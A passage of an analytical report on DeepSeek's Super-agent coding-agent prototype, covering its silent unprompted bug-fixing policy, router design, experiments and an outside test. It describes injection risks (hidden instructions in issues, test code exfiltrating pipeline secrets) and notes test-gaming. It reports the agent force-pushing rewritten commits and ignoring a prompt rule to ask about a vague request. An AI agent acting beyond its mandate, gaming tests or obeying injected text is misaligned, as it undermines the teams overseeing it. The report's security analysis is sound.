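The worker begins anyway. It creates a document with such a name on a test copy of the program and sees the blank label. It writes a short test that fails because of the bug and makes the two-line fix. That test and the project's other tests then pass. The people in the chat don't find out that it was working on the problem until it opens pull request 212 at 14:20.

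DeepSeek set up a policy of this kind, called "silently reproduce and fix", in an internal user group, according to 爱范儿. When someone reports a bug or discusses a change, the agent may try in the background to reproduce the problem and find a fix. It submits the result only if it has confirmed the problem and the fix is fairly simple, and otherwise says nothing. In DeepSeek's example, the pull request arrived while the team was still discussing a solution in the chat.

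The idea comes from speculative execution in processors. A program often reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result that the processor has not finished computing. The processor predicts which way the branch will go and runs the instructions on that side while it waits, holding back their results. If the prediction is right, it keeps the results and has lost no time; otherwise, it discards them and starts again on the other side. Modern processors predict well over 90% of branches correctly, so the time saved outweighs the occasional wasted work.

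The agent predicts that people will want this repair. Acting on that prediction saves the wait between the report and somebody taking the job, though it wastes tokens if the prediction is wrong. An assistant for office work could use the same method when a meeting invitation arrives, by checking the calendar, gathering background material and drafting a reply for the user to confirm.

An agent differs from a processor in two ways. A processor learns with certainty, within a tiny fraction of a second, whether it predicted correctly, whereas a person has to read an agent's pull request and decide. A processor can also discard its results almost completely, although security researchers showed in 2018, with an attack they named Spectre, that discarded instructions leave traces in the cache that an attacker can exploit. An agent's traces can be much larger. If the worker reproduces a bug on a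 shared test server instead of a private copy, it may fill a database with nameless documents that remain after it gives up. Early action is safe only while the attempts stay inside an environment that the system can discard.

### Wasted work and time saved

Counting only tokens, attempting a task looks cheap even if most attempts produce no pull request. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent* (2026) reports that the model calls in a hands-on test cost 3.99 yuan, about 60 cents. If each attempt costs that much and one in five leads to a pull request, a team pays about $3 in tokens per pull request.

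Human time matters more than token costs. Suppose a developer's time is worth $1 a minute, a review takes 5 minutes, and an accepted repair saves 30 minutes. If reviewers accept 80% of repairs, each pull request saves an average of 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19 minutes, or $19, against $3 in tokens. At a 30% acceptance rate, the team would still come out $1 ahead per pull request.

However, the policy produces only simple fixes, and a simple fix may save a developer much less than half an hour. If it saves 10 minutes, reviewers have to accept at least 80% of the pull requests for the team to lose no time overall. Requiring a confirmed bug and a simple repair probably raises the share that reviewers accept, but it also limits how much time each accepted repair saves. The policy should therefore be most useful for bugs that are easy to repair but tedious to reproduce.

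The calculation also shows why the agent's silence matters. Failed attempts, four out of five in the example, use tokens but take no one's time. 字母榜 describes the alternative, an agent that immediately announces it is analysing the problem, posts a progress update ten minutes later, and reports after half an hour that it could not reproduce the bug. If reading those messages took the people in the chat a total of two minutes per attempt, the four failures would take eight minutes for every pull request delivered, longer than the review. The project's aim, as quoted by Constantin, is to "take as little human attention as possible".

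Silence also keeps the filter's mistakes from interrupting the chat. If the model misclassifies a joke as a bug report, the worker finds nothing to reproduce and posts nothing. A team can therefore use a broad filter that catches nearly every real report, even if it starts some pointless investigations.

But the same silence can waste people's work. While the worker is busy, Jun may start fixing the same bug, since nothing in the chat shows that anyone has taken it. And when an attempt fails, the people who take over don't know what the worker has already ruled out. It would help them to know, for example, that it spent twenty minutes trying and failing to reproduce the bug on two operating systems. The record is still in the database, and the agent could find it through chained recall if someone asked, but people have to know there is something to ask about. A small mark beside Mei's message,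 visible in the chat but sending no notification, would solve most of this with very little distraction.

### When the reviewer wants a different fix

At 15:10 another developer, Tao, reviews pull request 212 and doesn't like the repair. It makes the label read "Untitled", but the document still has a name made of spaces, and Tao expects the same trouble in the search results. Tao comments on GitHub that the repair should instead make the program refuse such a name when the user saves the document, and should leave the label function alone.

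The comment passes the fixed rules because a permitted person posted it on one of the project's pull requests. The harness finds the first worker's subscription and delivers the comment directly to that worker. The second worker also receives the comment and can see that the function it was about to change will be reverted.

The first worker has the whole investigation in its history: Mei's two messages, the steps that reproduce the bug, the failing test and the reason for the original repair. It doesn't need to diagnose the bug again. It reverts the two lines, finds the code that saves documents, adds a check there, and changes the test to confirm that saving a name made of spaces is refused. Then it runs the project's tests and uploads the new version to the same pull request.

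A fresh session would have had to read the chat, the pull request and much of the code before it could do any of this. Its one advantage would have been starting without a history full of arguments for the first repair, which may make a model more likely to keep parts of that repair. Tao's request is explicit enough that this hardly matters here. If the comment had been vaguer, such as "can we solve this at the source?", a worker that had already settled on the label function might well have kept improving the label.

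The worker reports the change to the router, which still has access to Mei's original message. The router can then send a single reply in the chat where the bug first came up, saying that the program will now refuse blank names and that Tao still needs to approve the repair.

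## What the published code does and may do

If Mei's team had used the public prototype with its default settings, the agent would not have opened a pull request at 14:20. Mei described the fault without addressing the agent, and the prototype only records such messages under those settings, so someone would have had to ask for the fix.

### Setting it up

The prototype is a bundle of plugins for DeepSeek Harness. A team installs the version of the harness that DeepSeek specifies, adds the bundle and points it at one GitHub repository. The team can also connect Feishu.

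The agent also needs accounts to work under. 雷峰网, which tried the prototype on a small restaurant-ordering program, registered a new GitHub account for it and created a separate, ordinary user account on the computer. This is a sensible precaution because a program can generally do whatever its account can do. An agent using a developer's GitHub account could access every repository open to that developer, even though it is meant to work on only one.

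The prototype checks GitHub for new notifications every 60 seconds. 雷峰网 found that GitHub's notification appears about 20 seconds after a request, so the agent should be able to see a request after about 50 seconds on average. GitHub can also send each event as it happens, but then the team needs a machine that accepts connections from the internet. Regular checking works from an ordinary office computer, and the delay matters little for a task that takes several minutes.

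### From a request to a reply

Suppose Mei does ask. People usually make such requests on GitHub by opening an issue, an entry in a project's list of faults and requests. Mei opens one about the blank label and mentions the agent's account in it. The program confirms that Mei is on the list of people who may ask for work, then turns the request into a work item, called a ticket in the code.

Each task gets its own working directory and agent session, according to TechNode. The session keeps the task's history separate from those of other tasks, as the article proposes, and the directory keeps its files separate. If another worker is adding Jun's length limit at the same time, both can edit the label function without overwriting each other's drafts. Any conflict between the two versions appears later, in the pull requests.

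When the worker finishes, the agent replies in the issue where Mei asked, for example with a pull request. If Mei had asked in Feishu, the agent would have replied there. A web panel also gathers everything that needs a person's attention, and it showed 雷峰网 how many workers were running.

The router is called "main session" in the code, and its role is the reason for the name Super-agent. According to 雷峰网, Cui Tianyi explained on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that "super" means "above". A super-agent is a layer above the agents that do the work, whereas a subagent is a helper below the agent that started it.

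### When the agent speaks

The main rule in DeepSeek's manual for the prototype, which Constantin quotes, is "Take as little human attention as possible, and give as much value as possible." 字母榜 explains that DeepSeek thinks every message, notification, question and setting takes attention, and that any that isn't worth the attention should be removed. Including settings is unusual. Developers often add an option when they can't decide how a program should behave, which leaves the decision to every user.

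A message takes up more time in a group than in a private chat, because everyone may read it. If twelve people each spend ten seconds on a progress note, the team loses two minutes in total. With three such notes per task and 20 tasks a day, it would lose two hours a day. DeepSeek warns that an agent acting for a whole team can waste everyone's attention.

Once the prototype has taken on a task, it therefore posts again only when a result is ready, a person has to decide something, or it cannot do the task. After acknowledging Mei's issue, it might next post the pull request, ask whether the program should show "Untitled" or refuse a blank name, or report that it could not reproduce the fault.

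The internal "silently reproduce and fix" policy differs on the last point, since the agent does not report failed attempts. That makes sense for work that nobody requested, because nobody is waiting for the outcome, but Mei would be waiting.

Deciding when a question is worth asking is harder. Suppose a wrong guess wastes a five-minute review, and answering a question takes one person one minute. Asking then saves time if the chance of guessing wrong is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the agent asks in the group chat, the twelve readers spend another two minutes in total, and the threshold rises to 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Many more questions are worth asking if only the right person sees them. In the earlier example, asking Tao about blank names would probably have taken less time than making the repair that Tao rejected.

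### Acting without being summoned

According to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Super-agent can monitor developers' group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". DeepSeek's philosophy document for the prototype seems to contradict this. Constantin reports that under the document's rule, the agent acts only when someone asks or a team's own rule allows it.

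Both can be true because a team can give permission in advance through a standing rule, such as the earlier policy on investigating malfunctions. When Mei mentions the empty entry, nobody asks the agent to investigate that particular bug, but the team has already approved that kind of work. Similarly, a bank customer authorises a standing order once rather than every month. But the model, unlike the bank, has to interpret its instructions by judging whether Mei's message describes a malfunction.

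The two accounts also concern different versions. 雷峰网, which read the source code module by module, concluded that the Bloomberg description fits the internal instance. In the public prototype, a written rule isn't enough to start work. The team must also switch on a mode called "auto". Until then, as Pogorelec explains, the agent assesses requests that are not explicit and records those it would have accepted, but accepts none of them. This is how the two modes treat some common events:

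| Event | Default mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| A listed person mentions the agent and asks for work | Work starts | Work starts |
| Someone describes a bug without addressing the agent | Record only | Work starts if a written rule covers it |
| A bot posts a message about a failed test | Record only | Work starts if a written rule covers it |
| An unlisted person follows up on a task | Record only | The agent acts if a written rule covers it |

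The last row applies to Tao's review of pull request 212, which asks for a different fix. An agent in the default mode will not act on that request if Tao is not on the list, so a team should list its reviewers as well as the people who report bugs.

The advice is to switch to auto only after reviewing the records. If a team checks n records and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. That limit is 10% after 30 records without a mistake and 5% after 60. A team that collects three records a day would need four working weeks to reach 60.

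Even a clean record covers only part of what can go wrong. It shows which requests the agent would have taken on, so the team can use it to spot a joke misread as a bug report, but it is less help in finding real reports that the agent passed over. Since no worker starts, the team has to judge the quality of repairs from the tasks that people request explicitly.

### Who answers for the work

When the agent acts under a standing rule, the people who wrote the rule and switched on auto mode are mainly responsible. Mei only described a problem and may not have known that the message would start anything. DeepSeek supplied the code, but under the MIT licence, without any warranty.

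Responsibility is less clear when the model misreads the rule. For example, a colleague might complain that the sidebar is an ugly colour, and the agent might treat this as a malfunction and submit a new colour scheme that nobody authorised. The team still seems responsible, because it chose to let a model interpret the rule and can narrow the wording or return to the default mode. In practice, someone on the team needs to be in charge of the rules for them to be corrected.

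A second decision comes when the change enters the main version of the code. GitHub's auto-merge feature automatically merges a pull request once the required reviews and tests are complete, and it credits the merge to whoever turned the feature on. Pogorelec writes that, for this reason, the agent does not turn on auto-merge under its own account by default. A person therefore merges the change, and the project's history shows who did.

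A team can name a different account for merging in a prompt called "Delivery requirements". If that account belongs to a developer, the history could show the developer as having merged code they have never read. An account created only for this purpose would at least make it clear that the merging was automated.

### What the article describes and the code lacks

雷峰网's reading of the source shows which of the article's ideas the public code includes:

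| Design in the article | Public prototype |
|---|---|
| A router with separate workers | Included |
| Fixed rules filter events before a model judges them | Included |
| Follow-up messages go straight to the right worker | Included |
| Events arrive from chat, email, calendars and GitHub | GitHub and, optionally, Feishu |
| The router may not need a shell | The router has a shell |
| The loop runs in the cloud, apart from the stored records | Missing |
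| A small background program runs on the user's machine | Missing |
| A watchdog judges whether tasks are making progress | Missing |

The prototype has most of the scheduling but little of the persistence that the article proposes. Without the cloud loop, the agent stops when its host machine goes to sleep, so a team that wants it always online has to keep a computer running.

The attention rule makes the missing watchdog more serious. The agent should report when it cannot do a task, but a worker stuck in a useless loop has not concluded that it cannot, so it may report nothing while the costs increase. The watchdog in the full design would look for such loops, but in the prototype a person has to notice them.

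The router reads messages from everyone the agent listens to, so a misleading message could lead it to run commands it shouldn't in its shell. Without a shell, a misled router could do little more than start the wrong worker or send a bad reply. 雷峰网 does not consider the shell a problem, and it may not be one for speed, as long as the router doesn't run long commands.

The prototype also has only one router and one instance, so outsiders cannot use it to study how the design would scale to a large company. The code for running DeepSeek's experiments is missing. DeepSeek uploaded everything in a single commit (a recorded set of changes) 24 minutes before the article appeared, so the public history doesn't show how the code developed or which faults the team fixed.

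Less is known about how the internal instance differs. DeepSeek's examples show it acting on a bug report that wasn't addressed to it and following one task from a group chat to GitHub. Both would look the same with or without a cloud loop or a watchdog, so they don't show how much of the article's design the team uses internally.

### Permissions, pipelines, monitoring and checking

In *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, Smith (2026) names four challenges for teams that build and run software with such a system: permissions, pipeline security, observability and code verification. The prototype partly addresses each one.

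The published code's permission controls are strongest in limiting who may ask for work. The host, the ordinary program around the model, enforces the lists and rules, so a message, comment or quoted document cannot expand what the agent is allowed to do. The host compares account names with a list of permitted people, so a stranger cannot gain access by writing that a manager has just approved them. That claim might persuade the model if the list were only part of a prompt.

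A team can loosen this control by opening a whole chat or GitHub scope, which lets anyone in it request work by mentioning the agent. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally comment on a public repository, so opening the scope there could let strangers use the team's tokens.

The list also does not affect what a worker does once it has started. Mei might ask the agent to look into an issue that a stranger wrote with hidden instructions for the model. These instructions could not add the stranger to the list, but they might lead the worker to misuse the access it already has. That access depends largely on the accounts the team has set up, and 雷峰网's test found clear gaps in the prototype's permission controls.

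A pipeline, the automated chain that builds, tests and releases a program, is a security concern because it often runs new code before anyone has read it. On GitHub, many projects run their tests as soon as a pull request arrives. If the agent's branch is in the project's own repository, those tests may have access to passwords stored for the pipeline, and a misled worker could write a test that copies them elsewhere. Leaving the merge to people doesn't prevent this, because the tests run before the merge. Separate working directories don't prevent it either, because they keep drafts apart but don't restrict access to anything. The team has to protect itself, for example by having the agent submit changes from a fork, a separate copy of the repository, since GitHub by default withholds stored passwords from tests on such changes.

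People can tell from outside what the prototype is doing through the web panel, the records of requests it would have accepted, and the replies in the original conversations. These are less useful to a team that relies on the attention rule and has stopped checking, especially without a watchdog. A simple alarm for any task that runs longer than an hour or costs more than a set amount would partly address this, and it wouldn't need a model.

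The prototype relies on the project's tests and on the people who review and merge to verify code. Tests that a worker writes itself are weak evidence because they can contain the same misunderstanding as its repair. The first fix for the blank label passed every test, but Tao rejected it for a good reason. Human review is therefore the more important check. It is also the largest remaining demand on people's attention, so a team that follows the attention rule will be tempted to cut it.

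The host enforces the lists of permitted people but adds no merge logic of its own, so the default on merging depends on a prompt and on the model following it. This makes the default technically easy to remove. A team that wants a firm guarantee can require an approving review on GitHub before any merge. GitHub does not accept an approval from the account that opened the pull request, so the agent could not approve its own work.

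## DeepSeek's own experiments

DeepSeek tested Super-agent in a simulated workplace and published the results in section 7 of its article. The team measured how long tasks took, how much direct delivery reduced the router's work, and how much batching sped up the router's decisions. The public code doesn't include the programs that ran these tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat them.

钱 and colleagues reported that the simulation had about 300 messages and 20 requests for work. According to 李, the team compared the system with a single session that had a subagent tool. That is a fairly strong alternative because such a session can start helpers. When presenting the main results, 李 doesn't name the models or say how hard the tasks were, how closely the requests followed one another, how many events went into a batch, or how often the team repeated each test. These gaps limit what anyone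 can conclude from the results.

### How long people waited

Half of Super-agent's tasks finished within 12.4 minutes, and 95% finished within 15.7 minutes.

李 writes that Super-agent did significantly better than the single session. According to a post quoted on the news site Digg, the single session's 95th percentile was 29.5 minutes. If this second-hand figure is right, Super-agent cut the wait for the slowest tasks by almost 14 minutes, or nearly half. The figure doesn't show how much faster a typical task became, which would require the single session's median.

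The slowest tasks matter because people often need several results before they can go on. Suppose a release depends on five repairs whose delays are independent. The chance that all five finish within the median time of 12.4 minutes is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, compared with 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for the 95th percentile of 15.7 minutes. The 95th percentile is therefore much more useful for planning the release.

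How much a design like Super-agent helps depends on how close together requests arrive. Suppose three developers each ask for a ten-minute job, and one session handles the jobs in turn. The third developer waits 30 minutes if the requests arrive together, 20 if they arrive five minutes apart, and ten if they arrive ten minutes apart, which is the same as with separate workers. DeepSeek could therefore have made the advantage larger or smaller by changing the spacing, and a team that makes three requests a day would save little waiting time.

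The single session seems to have worked reasonably well. If all 20 requests had arrived at once and it had handled them one at a time, at 12 minutes each, the last would have finished after four hours. Either the requests were spread out or the session's subagents did much of the work in parallel.

Repetition also matters with only 20 requests. A sample of 20 independent tasks has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of the slowest 5%, so a single run could easily understate the longest delays. Five runs would bring that chance below 1% if the delays were independent, but they may not be, since one busy period can slow many tasks.

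Server speed also affects the results. Engineers at vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describe how one long request can delay the short ones queued behind it. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, they limited how much of a long request the server processed at each step. Responses near the slow end became roughly 2.3 times as fast, a larger speedup than the one from 29.5 to 15.7 minutes. If DeepSeek ran its two systems on differently loaded servers, the difference in load could account for some of the gap.

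### What direct delivery saves

When the team switched off direct delivery, the router made about 30% more decisions, and the tokens read from the cache rose 37%, from 23.23 million to 31.77 million. Cached reading probably grew faster than the number of decisions because each extra decision adds text to the router's history, which every later call has to read again.

For each token of a text, a model computes numbers that it uses to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the text before it, so a provider can cache them and charge less for reusing them. Providers still charge something for cached tokens because the numbers take up scarce memory and the model has to read them for every new token it writes. vLLM's engineers move some of these numbers to ordinary memory and disks between calls to make room for more sessions.

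On 1 May 2026, one user of Reasonix, a programming tool built for DeepSeek's models, sent 435 million input tokens to the V4 Flash model, and 99.82% of them came from the cache, according to the tool's makers. The bill was about $12 and would have been about $61 without caching. At the August prices used earlier, the same input would cost about $1.30, so DeepSeek had apparently cut the price of cached input about tenfold by then.

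The value of direct delivery therefore depends heavily on the model and its price. The table prices the experiment's token counts using DeepSeek's August list for its flash model and vLLM's list for Opus 5, a much more expensive model from Anthropic. The uncached rows show the cost of the same reading if the provider had to process it all again.

| Price | With direct delivery | Without it | Saving |
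|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek flash, cached | $0.07 | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| DeepSeek flash, uncached | $3.25 | $4.45 | $1.20 |
| Opus 5, cached | $11.62 | $15.89 | $4.27 |
| Opus 5, uncached | $116.15 | $158.85 | $42.70 |

Direct delivery saves two cents at DeepSeek's cached price, which would hardly justify building it. The stronger reasons to build it are that it reduces the router's load and the number of misdirected messages.

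### How much batching helps

Batching cut the router's time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. Even without the batch sizes, these figures give a rough idea of how large the batches were. If a call with a single event takes 6.4 seconds, a call with more events takes at least as long, so reaching 1.6 seconds per decision requires at least 6.4 ÷ 1.6 = 4 events in each call. The real batches were probably larger, because four events would be enough only if the extra three added no time.

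The earlier formula, time per decision = F ÷ n + c, shows why their size matters. For any batch size n, the two measurements determine F and c, and 60 ÷ c is the most events the router could handle per minute:

| Events in the call (n) | Fixed time (F) | Extra time per event (c) | Length of the call | Most events per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 seconds | 0.40 seconds | 8 seconds | 150 |
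| 10 | 5.3 seconds | 1.07 seconds | 16 seconds | 56 |
| 20 | 5.1 seconds | 1.35 seconds | 32 seconds | 45 |

The router had plenty of spare capacity if the 1.6 seconds came from batches of five, but if it came from batches of 20, the router was already fairly close to its limit and people had to wait half a minute for each call.

Most programming teams would stay well below any of these limits. Even a router that takes one event at a time, at 6.4 seconds each, can handle more than 560 an hour. Batching therefore matters mostly when events arrive in bursts, as 李 also notes. If a failed overnight test run produces 20 notifications at once, a router without batching needs 128 seconds to process them, while one that takes 1.6 seconds per decision needs 32.

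A faster decision is useful only if it is still correct, and time per decision doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that batching raises the share of misrouted requests from 2% to 5%. Over 100 requests, it saves the router eight minutes, but three more workers start the wrong job. At about 12 minutes each, they waste about 36 minutes of work, and someone then has to notice the mistakes.

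DeepSeek lists four open questions in the eighth section of its article, including how to extend the router, as 雷峰网 points out.

### Paying for speed with tokens

李 concludes that Super-agent uses more tokens in exchange for shorter and steadier completion times. It is hard to work out from the main results how many more tokens it uses than a single session, because the figures of 23.23 and 31.77 million compare Super-agent with and without direct delivery.

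They also count only the cheapest kind of token, cached input. At DeepSeek's August flash prices, if 2% of a session's input is new, that 2% costs about as much as the cached 98%. Super-agent probably spends more on new input, since each worker reads the code for itself. The most useful figure would be the cost of each finished task, with new input, cached input and output counted separately for both systems.

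Using more tokens to get a faster result could still be well worth the money. In 雷峰网's trial of the prototype, the model calls cost about 12 cents per task. If a single session had used a third as many tokens, in the same mix of types, Super-agent's extra cost would be 8 cents per task. A developer whose time is worth $1 a minute would recover that by getting the result about five seconds sooner.

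With a model that costs 100 times as much, the extra cost rises to $8, and the developer has to save eight minutes to justify it. Getting a result 14 minutes sooner doesn't necessarily save that much of the developer's time, because most people do something else while an agent works. The benefit is greatest when someone can't continue without the result, for example when a fault is keeping customers out of a program.

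### How closely the test resembles real work

The load was synthetic and the environment simplified, so 李 treats the results as a preliminary reference rather than a conclusion about a finished product. A synthetic load is still a reasonable way to test scheduling, because the team knows in advance which messages are real requests, can give every system the same stream, and can switch off one mechanism at a time. Direct delivery and batching should affect the router's workload in broadly similar ways in other settings, although the size of the effects will vary with the traffic.

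A bigger problem is that the test tasks all seem to have been about the same size. Super-agent's 95th-percentile time was only 3.3 minutes above its median, which suggests that the tasks varied little and that few had to queue. In a normal week, a team might ask for both a two-line repair and a change that takes an agent most of a day. Removing a 14-minute wait nearly halves a half-hour job but shortens a five-hour job by only about 5%.

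AgentX, a public benchmark cited by vLLM's engineers, gives some idea of how large real jobs are. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it from recordings of real programming sessions with agents. The median session had 43 turns and the median input was 142,000 tokens, which multiply to roughly 6 million input tokens per session, most of them cached. If DeepSeek's 23.23 million cached tokens covered all the work on 20 requests, each request used about 1.2 million, a fifth as much as a typical recorded session.

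That would mean the test tasks were small, but the count may cover only the router. A router with a history of 100,000 tokens would process 23.2 million tokens in 232 calls, which is plausible for a stream of about 300 messages. In that case, the count would not indicate how large the tasks were.

Subagents appeared in 44% of the recorded sessions, with a median of four in those sessions. On real projects, some workers would probably also finish alone while others started several subagents, so their completion times would be harder to predict than those in DeepSeek's test.

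Completion times also don't measure code quality. In the earlier example, the worker repaired the blank label quickly, but Tao rejected the repair. If reviewers reject one repair in three and each new attempt takes as long as the last, a task needs 1.5 attempts on average. Super-agent's 12.4 minutes would then become 18.6, not counting review time. A single session that takes longer per attempt but makes fewer mistakes could take less time overall, particularly when the requests are related.

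The comparison with a single session also leaves out the usual practice of running several sessions by hand. Separate sessions can work in parallel without a router, so they might finish tasks about as quickly as Super-agent's workers. DeepSeek's main argument for the router is that it saves people's attention, but none of these measurements includes the time people spend. A more direct test would give the same 20 requests to two groups of developers, one using Super-agent and the other using ordinary separate sessions, and record how long each developer spends reading messages, answering questions and reviewing code.

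## Reports from use

DeepSeek's Harness team is the main user of its own design. The internal instance helps develop DeepSeek Harness, so part of the agent's work is on the software it runs on.

### Two examples from inside DeepSeek

The team's article, as reprinted by 东方财富网, includes two screenshots from the internal instance. One shows the same agent taking part in a development task as it moves between a group chat and a pull request review on GitHub. The other shows the unprompted repair described earlier, which began after people mentioned a fault in a group chat.

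These examples suggest that each behaviour has worked at least once on a real project. But DeepSeek chose them, and good examples are easy to find when an agent hides its failed attempts. If developers reported ten faults a day and the agent repaired only one in twenty, the team would have ten successes to choose from after 20 working days. Screenshots of those successes would look just like screenshots from an agent that repairs nine in ten.

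The examples don't include the figures needed to tell these cases apart, such as the share of unprompted repairs that reviewers accepted, the number of false alarms, or the time developers saved. The simulated workplace experiments don't provide these figures either. 钱 and colleagues report that the team itself said those experiments did not assess real coding quality.

Daily use is still some evidence that the agent is useful, because programmers tend to drop tools that waste their time. The evidence is weaker here because the team's job is to develop this kind of software, which gives it good reason to keep running a flawed agent. Its members also know how to phrase requests for the agent and know the code well enough to spot a bad repair quickly. A team that installs the prototype on an unfamiliar project has neither advantage.

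According to Amplifying's index entry for DeepSeek Harness, public code carries no detectable signal that the software wrote it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet calculate a success rate by counting the agent's contributions to public projects.

### A test on a small restaurant program

The most detailed outside account is a test by 雷峰网, a Chinese technology site. It first appeared on 11 November and was reposted on the site itself on 1 December. The reporter, who writes as Rhea, wanted to know how people would discover that the router had missed something when they depend on it to tell them what every worker is doing. Rhea recalls that the adviser Wei Zheng warned a Tang emperor about rulers who listen to only one person. An earlier emperor had trusted a single eunuch, and the country was in chaos before he knew of it.

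Rhea built a private project for the test, a restaurant-ordering program with six modules and 12 tests, and planted several bugs in it. The router used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model and the workers used the stronger V4-Pro, which follows the article's advice on dividing the work. Rhea also wrote acceptance tests and kept them outside the project, where the workers couldn't see them. This was sensible, because a model that can read a test may write code that passes it without fixing the problem.

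The test covered two of the four questions DeepSeek left open: how people can step in once the sessions are hidden, and how to protect security and privacy. The other two, which concern larger routers and several instances, were not testable with the prototype.

### Five requests that disappeared

Rhea opened five GitHub issues within six seconds and mentioned the agent in each. The bugs to fix were rounding errors in order totals, stock levels that could fall below zero, dishes that came out in the wrong order, receipt times without leading zeros, and a case-sensitive menu search.

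After three minutes the agent had acknowledged none of the five issues, and the web panel showed no workers. GitHub had sent all five notifications, and the prototype's database showed that the program had read the issues. It had then dropped them without an error message.

雷峰网 found the cause in the source code. Each time the prototype checks GitHub, it accepts only issues created after the previous check began. GitHub's notification arrives about 20 seconds after an issue is created (22 seconds in this test), and by then the issue can be too old to be accepted.

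Suppose the checks begin at 14:00:00, 14:01:00 and 14:02:00, and Mei opens an issue at 14:00:50. The notification appears at 14:01:10, so the 14:01:00 check misses it. The 14:02:00 check finds it, but by then the program accepts only issues created after 14:01:00, so it permanently skips Mei's issue.

Any issue that someone opens in the last 20 seconds before a check meets the same fate. The share of lost issues is therefore:

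share lost = notification delay ÷ time between checks = 20 ÷ 60 = about 33%

Checking more often to make the agent faster would make the problem worse. The prototype would lose two in three issues with a check every 30 seconds, and all of them with a check every 20 seconds.

The bug also makes the prototype look faster, because the issues it loses are the ones that would have waited longest, between 60 and 80 seconds. The remaining issues reach the agent after about 40 seconds on average, compared with 50 if the program accepted every issue. A team that measured only response times would not notice that a third of the issues were missing.

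Rhea's five issues disappeared together because they were seconds apart. A six-second burst falls entirely inside the 20-second window about a quarter of the time. Rhea advises users not to send too many requests at once, to look for an acknowledgement after a minute, and to add a comment if there is none. Spacing requests out makes it less likely that they all disappear, but it doesn't reduce the share that do. If a team opens five issues at random times, the chance that at least one disappears is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

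The recommended one-minute wait is also a little short. When Rhea repeated the requests, the acknowledgements took about 83 seconds to appear, so a developer who follows the advice will sometimes repeat a request the agent has already received. Waiting two minutes would be safer.

Other users had found the bug before 雷峰网 published its test. On 31 October, the day of the release, a developer reported two defects, one of which caused messages with late notifications to be lost, and put a fix in a personal copy of the code. Another user reproduced the problem on 2 November. A separate report on 3 November traced it to the same time comparison that Rhea found, and another user confirmed that report two days later.

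The report of 3 November came with a patch that makes each check look back five minutes further. This makes the program find some issues several times, so the patch uses each trigger's identifier to discard the repeats. It also includes a test that fails if the bug returns. A request could still disappear if its notification took more than five minutes, almost 14 times the delay Rhea measured. According to 雷峰网, only other users had replied to either report, and DeepSeek had not commented.

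Several people got the prototype running well enough to find the same fault independently. But they filed these reports because something had gone wrong, and users whose requests all arrived had little reason to write. The reports are therefore good evidence about the bug, but they don't reliably show how often the prototype works.

A team that used this code every day and opened many issues would probably notice that a third of them went unanswered. So perhaps DeepSeek's developers mostly reach their agent through chat, or their internal version receives GitHub events in another way. In either case, DeepSeek's good experience with its own version may not carry over to people who download the public one.

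### Five repairs in under four minutes

Rhea then commented on each of the five issues, mentioning the agent again, and timed the comments to arrive just after a check had finished. All five comments reached the agent. Because of the timing, this doesn't show that a comment posted at a random moment would be as likely to reach it.

The panel showed five workers running at once. The first acknowledgements appeared about 83 seconds after the last comment, and the agent finished all five jobs a little over two minutes later. Its last reply, saying that a pull request was ready to merge, came 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment.

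All five repairs passed the hidden acceptance tests and broke none of the project's existing tests. Each pull request changed only the file with the bug and the matching test file. The agent posted each reply once and in the right issue, as the router is supposed to ensure.

Running the five jobs in parallel was a benefit of the design. In DeepSeek's own simulation, the single session had a tool for starting subagents but did not use it in any of its five runs, according to 钱 and colleagues. DeepSeek had given it a neutral prompt, and one that told it to use subagents might have made the comparison closer.

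Five successes out of five is encouraging, but five jobs are too few to establish the long-run success rate. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time would complete all five about one time in 20. Each bug was also in its own file, so the jobs were easy to keep apart, and Rhea knew exactly what was wrong. Unlike in the label example, no two workers had to change the same function, and no reviewer asked for a different approach. The jobs seem much smaller than those in DeepSeek's simulation, where the median task took 12.4 minutes.

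### Stepping in while the agent works

Rhea next tried to interfere with tasks that were already under way:

| What Rhea did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Changed the request partway through | The agent followed the change |
| Added a commit to the agent's branch | The agent kept it |
| Told the agent to stop while it was working | It stopped within 35 seconds |
| Told the agent to stop after it had delivered the work | It stopped the ticket, left the pull request open and did not reply |
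| Made a vague request | The agent did not ask what Rhea wanted |

People could therefore change or stop a task without knowing which session was handling it, which was one of DeepSeek's open questions. But they had little time to do so during small repairs, which took little more than two minutes. If an instruction to stop travels by the same route as an issue, it reaches the agent 20 to 80 seconds after someone posts it, so a person who hesitates for a minute may be too late.

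While following the changed request, the agent also took a risk by force-pushing, which replaces a branch's history on GitHub and can erase other people's commits. It had treated Rhea's comment as a review, and the prototype's rules credit reviewers as co-authors, so it rewrote existing commits to credit Rhea. No harm resulted, because the branch held only the agent's own commits at that point and the agent used a protected form of the command, which fails if the branch contains changes the agent has not fetched. The rule is still questionable, because it can leave a project's history listing someone as co-author of code they only commented on.

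The agent's failure to reply to the late instruction is a smaller fault. DeepSeek's documentation doesn't promise a reply, and silence is consistent with the attention rule. But in this case silence probably takes up more of the developer's attention than a reply would. A developer who sees the pull request still open can't tell whether the agent ignored the instruction, never received it, or received it and stopped. They have to open the web panel to find out, which takes longer than reading the word "stopped". The agent could make this clear with an emoji reaction on the comment, which wouldn't send anyone a notification.

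The agent's handling of the vague request is more worrying because the prototype already had instructions for it. DeepSeek's philosophy document tells the agent to ask one specific question at a time. A prompt also tells it not to treat a comment about taste as permission to choose a visual format, and to stop while the direction is undecided. Rhea therefore expected a question, but the agent didn't ask one. One trial can't show how often this happens, only that the model may not follow a rule that exists only in a prompt. The default of leaving merges to people also depends on a prompt.

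### Permissions

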